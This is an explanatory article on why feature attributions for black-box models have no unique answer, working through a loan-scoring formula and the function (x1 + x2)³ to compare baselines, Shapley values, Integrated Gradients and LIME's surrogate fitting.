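# Why feature importance in black-box models has no unique answer, and what SHAP and LIME each assume

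## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its features?

A feature is one of a model's inputs, such as an applicant's income or a word in an email. A feature attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. The two best-known attribution methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), can give different numbers for the same prediction of the same model, even when both work as designed. This is because "how much a feature contributed" has no single mathematical meaning without further assumptions, and LIME and SHAP make different ones.

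Suppose a lender uses a trained model f to score loan applications and turns one applicant down. Her data is x, her score is f(x), and she wants to know how much each item on her form counted. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, deals with the same problem of how a lender can explain the role of AI in a credit decision.

A black-box function is a trained model treated only as a rule f that turns inputs into an output. An explainer can feed it inputs and observe the outputs, but doesn't use its inner workings. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted an explainer to work under this restriction because people couldn't interpret many of the best models of the time, and because such an explainer would also work on future models. The output has to be one number, so for a model with several classes,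 Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of one class at a time. The explained input is the single case x whose prediction someone wants to account for, here the refused applicant.

An attribution describes only the function that the explainer queried. Journalists at The Markup, a news organisation, could not query Amazon's product recommendation system, so they trained a model to imitate it and computed SHAP values for the imitation. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit with several imitations of similar accuracy. "Brand is Amazon" was the most important feature in every imitation, but the order of the other features varied. An attribution also describes the model rather than the world, so income can contribute a lot to a loan score without affecting whether people repay.

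Most attributions also require comparing the explained input with either a baseline, which is a single reference input written x′, or a reference dataset, which is a collection of reference inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, lists the common choices: a row of zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or a reference made for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. For the loan, the baseline might be the average applicant and the reference dataset everyone who applied last year.

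### Three measures for a model that anyone can read

Let the lender's model be about as simple as a model can be:

f = 2 × income + 1 × years employed

Income is in tens of thousands of pounds, and the lender approves applicants who score 8 or more. The applicant earns £30,000 and has worked in her job for one year, so x = (3, 1) and her score is 7. The average applicant, (3, 4), has the same income but four years in the job, and scores 10.

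The importance of the two features could be measured by their weights, 2 and 1, or by each weight multiplied by the applicant's value, which gives 6 and 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both as natural attributions for a linear model. A third option is to multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Her income is average, so it contributes 2 × (3 − 3) = 0, and her short time in the job contributes 1 × (1 − 4) = −3.

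| Measure | Income | Years employed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | no particular meaning |
| Weight × value | 6 | 1 | 7, her score |
| Weight × (value − average) | 0 | −3 | −3, her score minus the average applicant's |

Income is twice as important as years employed in the first row, six times as important in the second, and of no importance in the third. The arithmetic is right and the model has no hidden parts, so the rows differ only because each is based on a different meaning of "contributed".

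The weight gives the effect of a small change. Another £5,000 a year would raise the applicant's score from 7 to 8 and get her the loan, even though her income has a contribution of zero on the bottom row. That zero is easy to misread as "my income makes no difference". The weights are useful for deciding what to change, as long as she also considers what she can actually change. The bottom row is useful for seeing how she differs from other people.

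Weights depend on the units of measurement. If income is measured in thousands of pounds, hers is 30 and its weight is 0.2, so years employed now has the larger weight, although every applicant's score is unchanged. Weight times value is also unchanged, since 0.2 × 30 is still 6, but it depends on where zero lies. If the lender's form asks for income above £20,000, her value in tens of thousands is 1, the formula gains a constant of 4, and the product falls from 6 to 2. The contribution relative to the average stays at zero through both changes, but it depends on which group is used for the average.

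Multiplying weight by value is also a comparison, with an applicant who has no income and no time in a job. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives the general rule that a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its reference value. Using zeros as the reference values gives the middle row of the table, and using the average applicant's values gives the bottom row. Haug, Zürn and colleagues found in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) that people who use attribution methods often settle for simple baselines such as all zeros. That may be harmless where zero means "absent", as with a word that does not occur in a text, but an applicant with zero income is an odd reference point for a loan decision.

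For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, SHAP returns the bottom row. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, state this as a corollary. (The corollary as printed takes the model's constant term as the starting value to which one adds the contributions. For the sum to equal f(x), the starting value has to be the average prediction, which is 10 here: 10 + 0 − 3 = 7.)

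The same choice arises in applied work. *BALANCE* (2023) describes a method for finding the cause of a fault in a computer system from its recorded time series. It starts with the regression coefficients as a "tempting choice", moves on to coefficient times input, and ends with the difference between the abnormal period and a baseline, which is the mean or median of the normal period. The engineer wants to know how the output would change if the abnormal readings returned to normal, so the task determines the baseline.

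*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates two kinds of attribution with two investments. One returns 1.05 per unit invested and the other returns 10, so measured by slope, the second is about ten times as important. But if an investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to her return and the second only 100. The paper calls the slope a "local" attribution and slope times input a "global" one, though those words usually mean something else.

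A benchmark can build in one of these answers without many people noticing. OpenXAI, a public test suite for explanation methods, takes the coefficients of a logistic regression (a linear score passed through an S-shaped curve to give a probability) as the true explanation of every prediction the model makes. Rawal and colleagues object that this rewards LIME and methods based on slopes, which can recover the coefficients, and penalises SHAP, whose numbers change from one input to the next. They are not neutral, because they are promoting their own method, whose results resemble SHAP's on this benchmark. But their objection holds for the loan formula. A test that takes (2, 1) as the truth will mark (0, −3) as wrong, even though (0, −3) correctly describes how this applicant differs from the average one.

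### One prediction, or the whole dataset

A local explanation usually concerns one prediction, and a global one ranks the features by how much they matter to the model over a whole dataset. Suppose the lender's reference dataset has four applicants, including the refused applicant, A. The last two columns give contributions relative to the average of the four, which is still (3, 4).

| Applicant | Income | Years employed | Score | Contribution of income | Contribution of years |
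|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 7 | −4 | +1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 14 | +4 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 | +2 |

A and B have the same score and were both refused, but for different reasons. A common way to rank features globally is to average the absolute values of each feature's contributions over the dataset. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) does this with weight times value. Here the averages are 2 for income and 1.5 for years employed. Income is the more important feature for the model as a whole but contributed nothing to A's score, so a lender who sends her the global ranking has not explained her refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned in 2016 that a feature can matter globally but not in a particular case, or the other way round.

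The four applicants also show how much the contributions depend on who is in the reference dataset. If the lender compares A only with C and D, the two who got loans, the feature averages become (4, 5). A's income then contributes −2 and her time in the job −4, which together account for the 6 points between her score and their average score of 13. If the lender compares her with B alone, her income contributes +4. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore argues that the reference is part of the question, and that the person who wants the explanation should choose it deliberately. Existing methods had tended to treat it as a technical detail. Most refused applicants probably want to know why they were refused compared with people who were approved, rather than compared with the average of everyone who applied.

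### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, which people apply to a finished model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Sarpong and Commey distinguish interpretability from attribution. They define interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or change a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Attribution is the narrower task of splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature.

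Lundberg and Lee start from the view that a simple model is its own best explanation, and that a complex model needs a simpler stand-in because nobody can understand it as a whole. The loan formula partly supports this. Anyone who has the formula can work out whatever they want from it, including all three rows of the first table, without having to pick one. They have to choose only when they must reduce the formula to one number per feature. A readable model therefore makes its users much less dependent on attributions, but it does not make the attribution unique. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that some linear models aren't readable, because no user could follow the weights when hundreds or thousands of features matter.

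### Where LIME and SHAP come from, and who uses them

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, and a model. One of their examples was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

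SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) followed a year later. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a feature adds to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be introduced. Lundberg and Lee presented it as a framework that covered six existing methods, including LIME.

By August 2026 the SHAP and LIME papers together had over 100,000 citations, according to Rawal and colleagues, who call the methods the most common in practice. Citations measure academic attention more than use, but counts of use mostly support that claim. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 journal articles from 2017 to 2023 that explained predictions from numerical data, and found SHAP in 35 of them and LIME in 10. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of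 15 language-processing experts had used SHAP-based methods and 7 had used LIME. In credit scoring, the post-hoc methods that researchers mostly study are SHAP and LIME, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review, found 61 studies with some form of explanation, of which 45 used plain feature-importance rankings, 9 used SHAP and one used LIME. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the FCA, found that 75% of firms already used AI. *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that 81% of the respondents that used AI had some explainability method, most often feature importance or Shapley values.

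The loan formula is an easy case because an extra year in the job adds one point whatever the applicant earns. Once somebody has fixed the baseline, each feature's contribution follows by simple arithmetic. In most trained models, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, so fixing a baseline is not enough to determine the contributions. This leaves open whether mathematics alone can pick out one attribution, and whether the uniqueness theorem that Lundberg and Lee presented for SHAP does so. If mathematics cannot, users of LIME or SHAP need to know which further assumptions determine the attribution, how much the numbers change when those assumptions change, and what a refused applicant or her lender can safely conclude from the numbers.

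## Why does a general function have no unique attribution?

When the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, part of the change in a model's output appears only when two or more features change together. This part is the interaction, and it belongs to no single feature. A function with two features is enough to show the problem:

f = (x1 + x2)³

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses this function to compare two attribution methods. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 6³ = 216 at the explained input (5, 1). How much of the 216 comes from x1, and how much from x2?

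### Five answers for one function

The simplest approach is to start at the baseline and change each feature alone. Changing x1 from 0 to 5 raises the output from 0 to 125, and changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises it from 0 to 1, so the attribution is (125, 1).

An explainer could equally well start at the input being explained and set each feature back to 0 separately. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 215, from 216 to 1. Setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 91, from 216 to 125. The attribution is now (215, 91).

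Another option is to switch the features on one at a time and average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. If x1 comes first, it adds 125 and x2 then adds 91. If x2 comes first, it adds 1 and x1 then adds 215. The averages, 170 for x1 and 46 for x2, are Shapley values. This version is called Baseline Shapley because absent features take their values from a single baseline.

Integrated Gradients moves both features gradually along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input and adds up the slopes along it. At a fraction α of the way, the input is (5α, α) and x1 + x2 is 6α. The slope of f with respect to each feature is then 3 × (6α)² = 108α², which averages 36 over the line. Since x1 changes by 5 and x2 by 1, the attribution is (5 × 36, 1 × 36) = (180, 36).

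Finally, an explainer could ignore the baseline and take the slopes at the explained input itself. Both are 3 × 6² = 108.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on alone | 125 | 1 | 126 |
| Switch off alone | 215 | 91 | 306 |
| Average over the two orders | 170 | 46 | 216 |
| Integrated Gradients | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| Slope at the explained input | 108 | 108 | 216 |

Depending on the rule, x1 is 125, 2.4, 3.7 or 5 times as important as x2, or equally important. These numbers are all exact, and the function is fully known. Averaging over orders and Integrated Gradients always give numbers that add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. The slopes add up to 216 only by coincidence. At (5, 2), they add up to 294, but the output is 343.

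### How the rules divide the interaction

Multiplying out the cube shows where the disagreement comes from:

(x1 + x2)³ = x1³ + 3x1²x2 + 3x1x2² + x2³

At (5, 1), the four terms are 125, 75, 15 and 1. The first depends only on x1 and the last only on x2. The middle two depend on both features and are zero if either feature is zero, so 75 + 15 = 90 of the 216 units come from interaction.

Switching each feature on alone leaves out the 90 units, so the sum is only 126. Switching each off alone counts them twice, once for each feature, so the sum is 306. In each order, the 90 units go to whichever feature comes second. Averaging over the two orders therefore gives each feature 45 of them, for totals of 125 + 45 = 170 and 1 + 45 = 46.

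Integrated Gradients splits each joint term in proportion to its exponents. In 3x1²x2, x1 has exponent 2 and x2 has exponent 1, so x1 gets 50 of the 75 units and x2 gets 25. In 3x1x2², x1 gets 5 of the 15 units and x2 gets 10. The total is 125 + 50 + 5 = 180 for x1 and 1 + 25 + 10 = 36 for x2. The split follows the exponents because multiplying a term's slope in a feature by that feature's value gives the term times the feature's exponent. With a baseline of zero, the ratio between the two features' products is the same at every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

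The two complete methods differ only in whether each feature changes all at once or gradually. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that one can divide each feature's change into small steps, treat every step as a separate feature, and average over all orders of the steps. For the cube, the result is (170, 46) with one step per feature, (175, 41) with two, and (179, 37) with ten. As the steps get smaller, it approaches the Integrated Gradients result of (180, 36).

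Which of these is better cannot be decided by mathematics alone. Sundararajan and Najmi find the result of Integrated Gradients "a bit more principled" for the cube, since 180 to 36 is the same ratio as 5 to 1. They also note that the two methods use different intermediate inputs. For a photograph with an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the photograph, whereas Baseline Shapley tends to produce odd mixtures of black and real pixels. But Integrated Gradients needs slopes, so it does not work on models whose output moves in jumps, such as ensembles of decision trees.

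Some functions consist only of interaction. Let f be the smaller of x1 and x2, again with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (5, 1), so that the output is 1. Neither feature can raise the output by itself. Averaging over the orders gives 0.5 to each, because whichever comes second raises the output by 1. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley here, but their own definition gives 0.5 each.) Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because x2 is the smaller value all along the line. Both attributions are sensible, since the function needs both features to raise the output, but only x2 limits it along that line.

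This disagreement disappears when the features don't interact. For f = x1³ + x2³, switching on, switching off, averaging over orders and Integrated Gradients all return (125, 1). Each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other feature's value, so any rule that compares the explained input with the same baseline gives the same result. The slopes, 75 and 3, still differ from these values because they measure the effect of a small change rather than the difference from the baseline.

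### Splitting a function into separate and joint terms

Multiplying out works for a cube, but a neural network does not come as a polynomial. Functional decomposition does the same job for any function. It writes f as a constant, plus one term for each single feature, plus one term for each pair, each group of three, and so on:

f(x1, x2) = constant + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + g12(x1, x2)

This equation alone does not determine the terms. Someone could choose any g1 and g2 and put whatever is left over into g12. To fix them, one must first decide what the model outputs when some features are missing. The value function v(S) is a rule for this: it states the output when only the features in the set S are known. The constant is then v of the empty set, the term for x1 is the change in v when x1 becomes known, and the joint term is what remains:

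g12 = v(both) − v(x1 only) − v(x2 only) + v(neither)

For the cube with a baseline of zero, this is 216 − 125 − 1 + 0 = 90. The joint terms for larger groups follow the same way, by subtracting the terms of all smaller groups.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove that every valid additive decomposition arises from some way of removing features. Any attribution method based on removal therefore comes with a decomposition, even if its inventors did not intend one. Removing features in a different way also changes the terms of the decomposition, so the interaction depends on the removal method as well as the function.

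In the cube example, suppose an explainer averages over a population in which each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of the other, instead of setting an absent feature to 0. The average member of this population is still (0, 0), and the average output is still 0. But if only x1 = 5 is known, the average output is now 140, the mean of (5 − 1)³ = 64 and (5 + 1)³ = 216, rather than 125. If only x2 = 1 is known, the average output is 4 rather than 1. The interaction falls from 90 to 72, and the average over orders changes from (170, 46) to (176, 40).

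| Term at (5, 1) | Absent features set to 0 | Absent features averaged over −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 125 | 140 |
| x2 alone | 1 | 4 |
| Joint | 90 | 72 |
| Total | 216 | 216 |

The polynomial terms are therefore not the "real" decomposition of the cube. They are the decomposition that corresponds to a baseline of zero.

Even after the terms are fixed, an attribution rule has to divide the joint ones. The Shapley value divides each joint term equally among its features, so each feature gets half of a two-way term and a third of a three-way term. Other rules, some of them also symmetrical, give different answers. Suppose a lender approves an applicant (output 1) if she passes all three checks and refuses her (output 0) otherwise, and she passes all three. The whole output is then a single three-way interaction. The Shapley value gives each check 1/3. Changing one check at a time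 from pass to fail gives each check 1, because a single failure means refusal. Starting with all three failed and changing only one to a pass gives each check 0, because the other two still fail. Changing them to passes one after another in a fixed order gives 1 to the last check and 0 to the others.

The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, gives each check 1/4. It averages a check's effect over all sets of the other features rather than over all orders, and a check makes a difference in only one of the four possible sets, the one where the applicant has passed both other checks. These shares add up to 3/4, so the Banzhaf value is not complete. But it has another advantage when two features are merged. If the lender records two of the checks as one, the combined check gets 1/2, the sum of the two separate shares. Under the Shapley value, the same two checks have 2/3 between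 them before the merger and 1/2 after it, although the lender's decisions have not changed. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, accept that the choice between these properties may depend on the use.

### The choices that a method has to make

Covert, Lundberg and Lee examined 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, and found that three choices describe each one: how it removes features, which model output it explains, and how it summarises the effects of the removals.

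| Choice | Some of the options | Effect on the share of x1 in the cube |
|---|---|---|
| How to remove a feature | Set it to zero or another default; average over other values; blur part of an image; train a new model without it | 170 with a baseline of zero, 176 with the population of −1 and +1 |
| Which output to explain | The prediction, its log-odds, or the model's error | 170 of 216 for the cube, 5 of 6 for its cube root |
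| How to summarise | Remove one feature; add one feature; average over all orders; fit a linear model | 215, 125 or 170 for the first three |

The choices are independent, so any way of removing features can be combined with any output and any summary. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing the parts of existing ones. Methods with separate names and literatures can also be very similar. SHAP and two older Shapley-based methods, IME and QII, explain the same output with the same summary and differ only in how they remove features. For images, LIME and the Occlusion method, which blanks out one patch at a time, differ mainly in how they summarise.

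Most models need a value for every input, so a feature can't simply be removed. Setting it to zero replaces it with another value, which the model may process as real data. Blurring an image removes fine detail but leaves large shapes, such as a mountain, recognisable. Training a separate model for each set of features avoids invented values, but the explanation then depends on models other than the one being explained.

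An attribution has to summarize because there are more combinations of features than features. A model with 12 features has 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of known features, each with its own value of v, and an attribution compresses these values into 12 numbers. Different summaries lose different information. Integrated Gradients does not fit neatly into this scheme because it never removes a feature completely. Its user still has to choose a baseline and an output, but the straight line from the baseline to the input replaces the other two choices.

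### Probability or log-odds?

It's easy to overlook that many classifiers have more than one output to choose from. They first compute a score and then turn it into a probability. In a logistic regression, the linear score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and an S-shaped curve turns it into a probability. A lender may then apply a threshold to turn the probability into a decision.

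All three outputs put applicants in a consistent order, but their interactions differ. For example, the cube and its cube root, x1 + x2, rank all inputs the same way. The cube root has no interaction, and every rule based on the zero baseline gives x1 and x2 shares of 5 and 1. Cubing the output creates the 90 units of interaction that the rules divide differently. The S-shaped curve likewise creates interaction in a logistic regression.

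In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) calculated Shapley values for all three outputs of such a model with two independent, normally distributed features. On the log-odds scale, a feature's contribution depends only on its weight and on how far its value is from the mean. On the probability scale, it also depends on the other feature and on how widely both features vary.

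In one of Kumar and Chandran's settings, the average log-odds are 1, and the effects of the two features have standard deviations of 2 and 1. An applicant who is average in both features has log-odds of 1, so both contributions are zero in log-odds. Her probability of approval is about 73%, but the average probability over all applicants is only about 64%, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%, and applicants above the mean gain less than those below it lose. The Shapley values must add up to this difference, and the formulas assign about 7 percentage points to the more variable feature and 2 to the other. If one of her values were very slightly below average, that feature's contribution would be negative in log-odds but still positive in probability.

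Such disagreements affect more than a few unusual applicants. Kumar and Chandran simulated a million applicants for each setting. In this one, the log-odds and probability attributions disagreed about the sign of a feature's attribution for 10.7% of applicants and about the most important feature for 5.5%. Between log-odds and the final decision, the figures were 23.9% and 10.8%. The disagreement between log-odds and probability almost vanished when the features varied very little, because a short stretch of the S-curve is nearly straight. These percentages come from a simple two-feature model and are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs elsewhere, but the mechanism applies wherever a curve converts a score into a probability.

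Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the lender uses. That is the probability if the lender is estimating expected defaults, and the decision if it is accepting or refusing an application. This is sensible, but the decision changes abruptly at the threshold, so two applicants with almost identical data can get very different attributions if they fall just on opposite sides of it.

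### What exactly is not unique?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) state in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that mathematics provides no unique way to determine each feature's contribution to a decision when the black-box function is complicated. They call the task "underdetermined". The equation a + b = 216 is underdetermined in the same sense, because it has many solutions and needs a further condition to have only one.

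The cube proves that the function, the explained input and the baseline do not determine the attribution, even with three added conditions. The attribution must be complete, give zero to a dummy feature (one that never changes the output), and give the obvious answer when there is no interaction. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions for the same baseline, but Baseline Shapley returns (170, 46) and Integrated Gradients returns (180, 36). Adding more conditions can determine the attribution, as the uniqueness theorems for the two methods do, but someone has to choose those conditions.

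Attribution is still possible, and it isn't arbitrary. If a rule for the cube is complete and divides the 90 units of interaction without giving either feature a negative share, x1 gets between 125 and 215 and x2 gets between 1 and 91. So x1 is more important under every such rule. The choice of rule matters more when the interaction is larger relative to the separate effects. At (5, 4), the output is 729, of which x1 alone accounts for 125, x2 alone for 64, and the interaction for 540. Giving most of the interaction to x2 reverses the ranking.

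A natural objection is that the five answers do not conflict, because they answer five different questions. One question is how much the output would fall if x1 went back to 0 and x2 stayed at 1, and the answer is exactly 215. If the question is instead how much x1 adds on average when the features arrive in random order, the answer is exactly 170. On this view, the answer is not unique only because the word "contributed" is vague, and a precise question would have a single answer.

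The objection is correct about each question. It is also useful in practice, since someone who wants to know what would happen without x1 should ask for the 215 and doesn't need a method that divides the total. But it doesn't restore a unique attribution, because mathematics can't determine which question to ask. The difficulty is greatest for the question people most often use attribution methods to answer, which is how much of the 216 is due to x1. We can check 125 and 215 by running the model on a changed input, but no such test can decide between 170 and 180. Two people could know the output of f for every possible input and still disagree about x1's share, because they divide the interaction differently.

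An explainer can report the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the features, giving 125 for x1, 1 for x2 and 90 for the two together. This is more informative than any of the five pairs of numbers, and it's easy to read for two features. The result still depends on the baseline, as the change from 90 to 72 showed, and it quickly becomes unwieldy as features are added. With 12 features there are 4,095 separate and joint terms, so in practice an explainer has to leave most of them out or fold them into the shares of single features.

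## What does LIME compute, and what does it assume?

LIME fits a linear formula, called a surrogate model, to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the input. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. If the black box has joint terms, which depend on several features together, the regression assigns their effects to single features.

### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues first replace the model's inputs with features that a person can read. Each one is either on (1) or off (0), and all of them are on in the explained input. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret, but its LIME explanation refers only to the presence of words. LIME then repeats three steps, 5,000 times by default:

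1. Switch off a random selection of the readable features.
2. Turn the resulting pattern back into an input that the model accepts, and record the model's output.
3. Give this copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the explained input and σ is the kernel width.

A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. With a small width, only close copies count. With a very large one, all copies count almost equally. LIME then chooses the coefficients of the surrogate g to minimise the weighted sum of squared errors:

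sum over all copies of weight × (f(copy) − g(pattern))², where g = b0 + b1z1 + b2z2 + …

Here each z is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. In general, Ribeiro and colleagues minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is this sum, π stands for the weights, and Ω penalises complexity. The surrogate g could also be a small decision tree. For linear surrogates, they set the penalty to infinity if more than K coefficients are nonzero. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select K features with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by least squares.

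The meaning of "off" depends on the type of data. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the public code for text, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the code for tables.

| Data | Readable feature | Meaning of "off" | Distance from the explained input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A distinct word | Every occurrence of the word deleted | Cosine distance, which here depends only on the share of words deleted |
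| Image | A patch of similar, adjoining pixels | The patch greyed out | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance |
| Table | The value lies in the same range as in the explained input | A value from another range | Square root of the number of features in another range |

For tables, LIME's code divides each column into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the data. Switching a feature "off" replaces its value with one from another range rather than removing it. If the refused loan applicant's one year in her job puts her in the lowest quarter, switching that feature off gives her a job tenure from one of the upper three quarters.

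The user or software developer must choose six things before LIME can return any numbers: the readable features, the sampling rule, the distance, the kernel width, the linear form of the surrogate, and the limit K. The readable features determine what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a list of present and absent patches cannot explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

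LIME's sampling is less local than its name suggests. For text, the code draws the number of words to delete evenly between one and all of them, so on average about half the words are missing. For tables, it draws each feature's range at random, so with 12 features of four ranges each, a copy matches the explained input on only three features on average. It also draws each feature separately, even if two features are closely related in the data. Only the distance and the width therefore keep the explanation close to the input, and the defaults don't restrict it much. At the default width for text, a copy that has lost half its words still has half the weight of the complete text.

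LIME assumes that the model is approximately linear near the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model curves strongly even there, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user. Because LIME limits each explanation to K features, a zero weight may only mean that the feature was not among the K selected.

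### Fitting the cube by hand

Suppose LIME explains the cube function f = (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1), and turning a feature off sets it to 0. There are only four on/off patterns, so a reader can check the whole fit. Suppose also that LIME samples the four patterns equally often and has no limit on the number of features. The squared distance is the number of features that are off, and with a width of about 1.2, each feature that is off halves the pattern's weight.

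| Pattern | Output of f | Weight | Surrogate | Error | Error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 216 | 1 | 206 | 10 | 10 |
| Only x1 on | 125 | 1/2 | 145 | −20 | −10 |
| Only x2 on | 1 | 1/2 | 21 | −20 | −10 |
| Both off | 0 | 1/4 | −40 | 40 | 10 |

The best-fitting surrogate is g = −40 + 185z1 + 61z2. The weighted errors in the last column sum to zero over all four patterns, over the two with x1 on, and over the two with x2 on, so no change to the three coefficients can reduce the weighted sum of squares.

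LIME attributes 185 to x1 and 61 to x2. These add up to 246, although the output rises by only 216 from the baseline, because the surrogate rises from −40 at the baseline to 206 at the explained input, while the true output rises from 0 to 216. LIME doesn't have the completeness property, and the surrogate need not be exact even at the input it is meant to explain.

A different kernel width gives different coefficients. Each feature that is off multiplies a sample's weight by a factor q, which is less than 1 and depends on the width. The fitted coefficient for each feature is its separate effect, 125 or 1, plus 90/(1 + q), where 90 is the interaction.

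| Kernel width | q | x1 | x2 | Intercept | Surrogate at (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 170 | 46 | −22.5 | 193.5 |
| 1.2 | 1/2 | 185 | 61 | −40 | 206 |
| 0.85 | 1/4 | 197 | 73 | −57.6 | 212.4 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 215 | 91 | −90 | 216 |

At one end of the table, LIME divides the 90 units of interaction equally between the features, as the Shapley value does. At the other end, it assigns all 90 to each feature, as switching each feature off alone does. Only the width changes between rows; the model, the input, the meaning of "off" and the samples stay the same. Without interaction, the width would make no difference. For example, x1³ + x2³ gives (125, 1) in every row.

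With two features, a regression with equal weights returns the Shapley values, but with more than two it needs particular weights to do so. For the lender with three checks, equal weights over the eight patterns give each check its Banzhaf value of 1/4 instead of its Shapley value of 1/3.

Limiting the explanation to one feature (K = 1) would leave x1 at 185 and remove x2. A reader who saw only "x1: 185" could not tell whether x2 had contributed 61 or nothing.

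### What LIME returns for a linear model

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated the coefficients that a simplified version of LIME for tabular data approaches as the number of samples grows, if the model is linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope in that feature, so a feature the model ignores gets zero, but the factor of proportionality differs between features. For f = 10x1 − 10x2, with eight other features that the model ignored, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep. Lowering the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the coefficient of x2 vanish.

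This happens because the readable feature only records whether x2 lies in the same range as in the explained input. Its coefficient is the slope times the difference between the average x2 inside that range and the average outside it. In the simplified version, each copy's weight depends on its exact distance, so changing the width changes both averages. At one width the two averages are equal, and the coefficient is zero however steep the slope.

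The default code, by contrast, counts only how many features lie in another range, so the width doesn't affect the average of a feature inside or outside its range. Garreau and von Luxburg found in their second paper that the width therefore doesn't affect the coefficients of a linear model, though the number of ranges does.

In the loan formula, 2 × income + 1 × years employed, suppose the four ranges for years employed have averages of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The applicant is in the lowest range and the other three average 5, so LIME's coefficient for years is 1 × (1 − 5) = −4. This is much closer to −3, her contribution relative to the average applicant, than to +1, the model's weight for years. With four evenly filled ranges, the coefficient is exactly 4/3 of that contribution. So for a linear model, LIME for tables gives roughly the same answer as SHAP.

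Her coefficient for income is sensitive to how the ranges are drawn. With four ranges averaging 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, her income of £30,000 lies on the boundary between the second and third. The coefficient is −1.33 if her income is slightly below that boundary and +1.33 if it is slightly above. With five ranges averaging 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, she is in the middle one and the coefficient is 0.

Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10. For an input near the centre, increasing the number of ranges from four to five brought every coefficient close to zero. They object that changing the ranges alone should not erase a meaningful feature. A coefficient of zero is defensible for an applicant with average income, but it is harder to defend getting −1.33, 0 or +1.33 for practically the same income.

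Two applicants whose features fall in the same ranges also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. One surrogate cannot match both scores, which is another reason LIME's coefficients don't account exactly for f(x).

When features interact, the width also matters in the default code. Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as they varied the width on a model of wine quality. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar case in text, where the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. (The default is 0.25 on this scale, and 25 in the code, which multiplies distances by 100.) They know of no principled way to choose the width.

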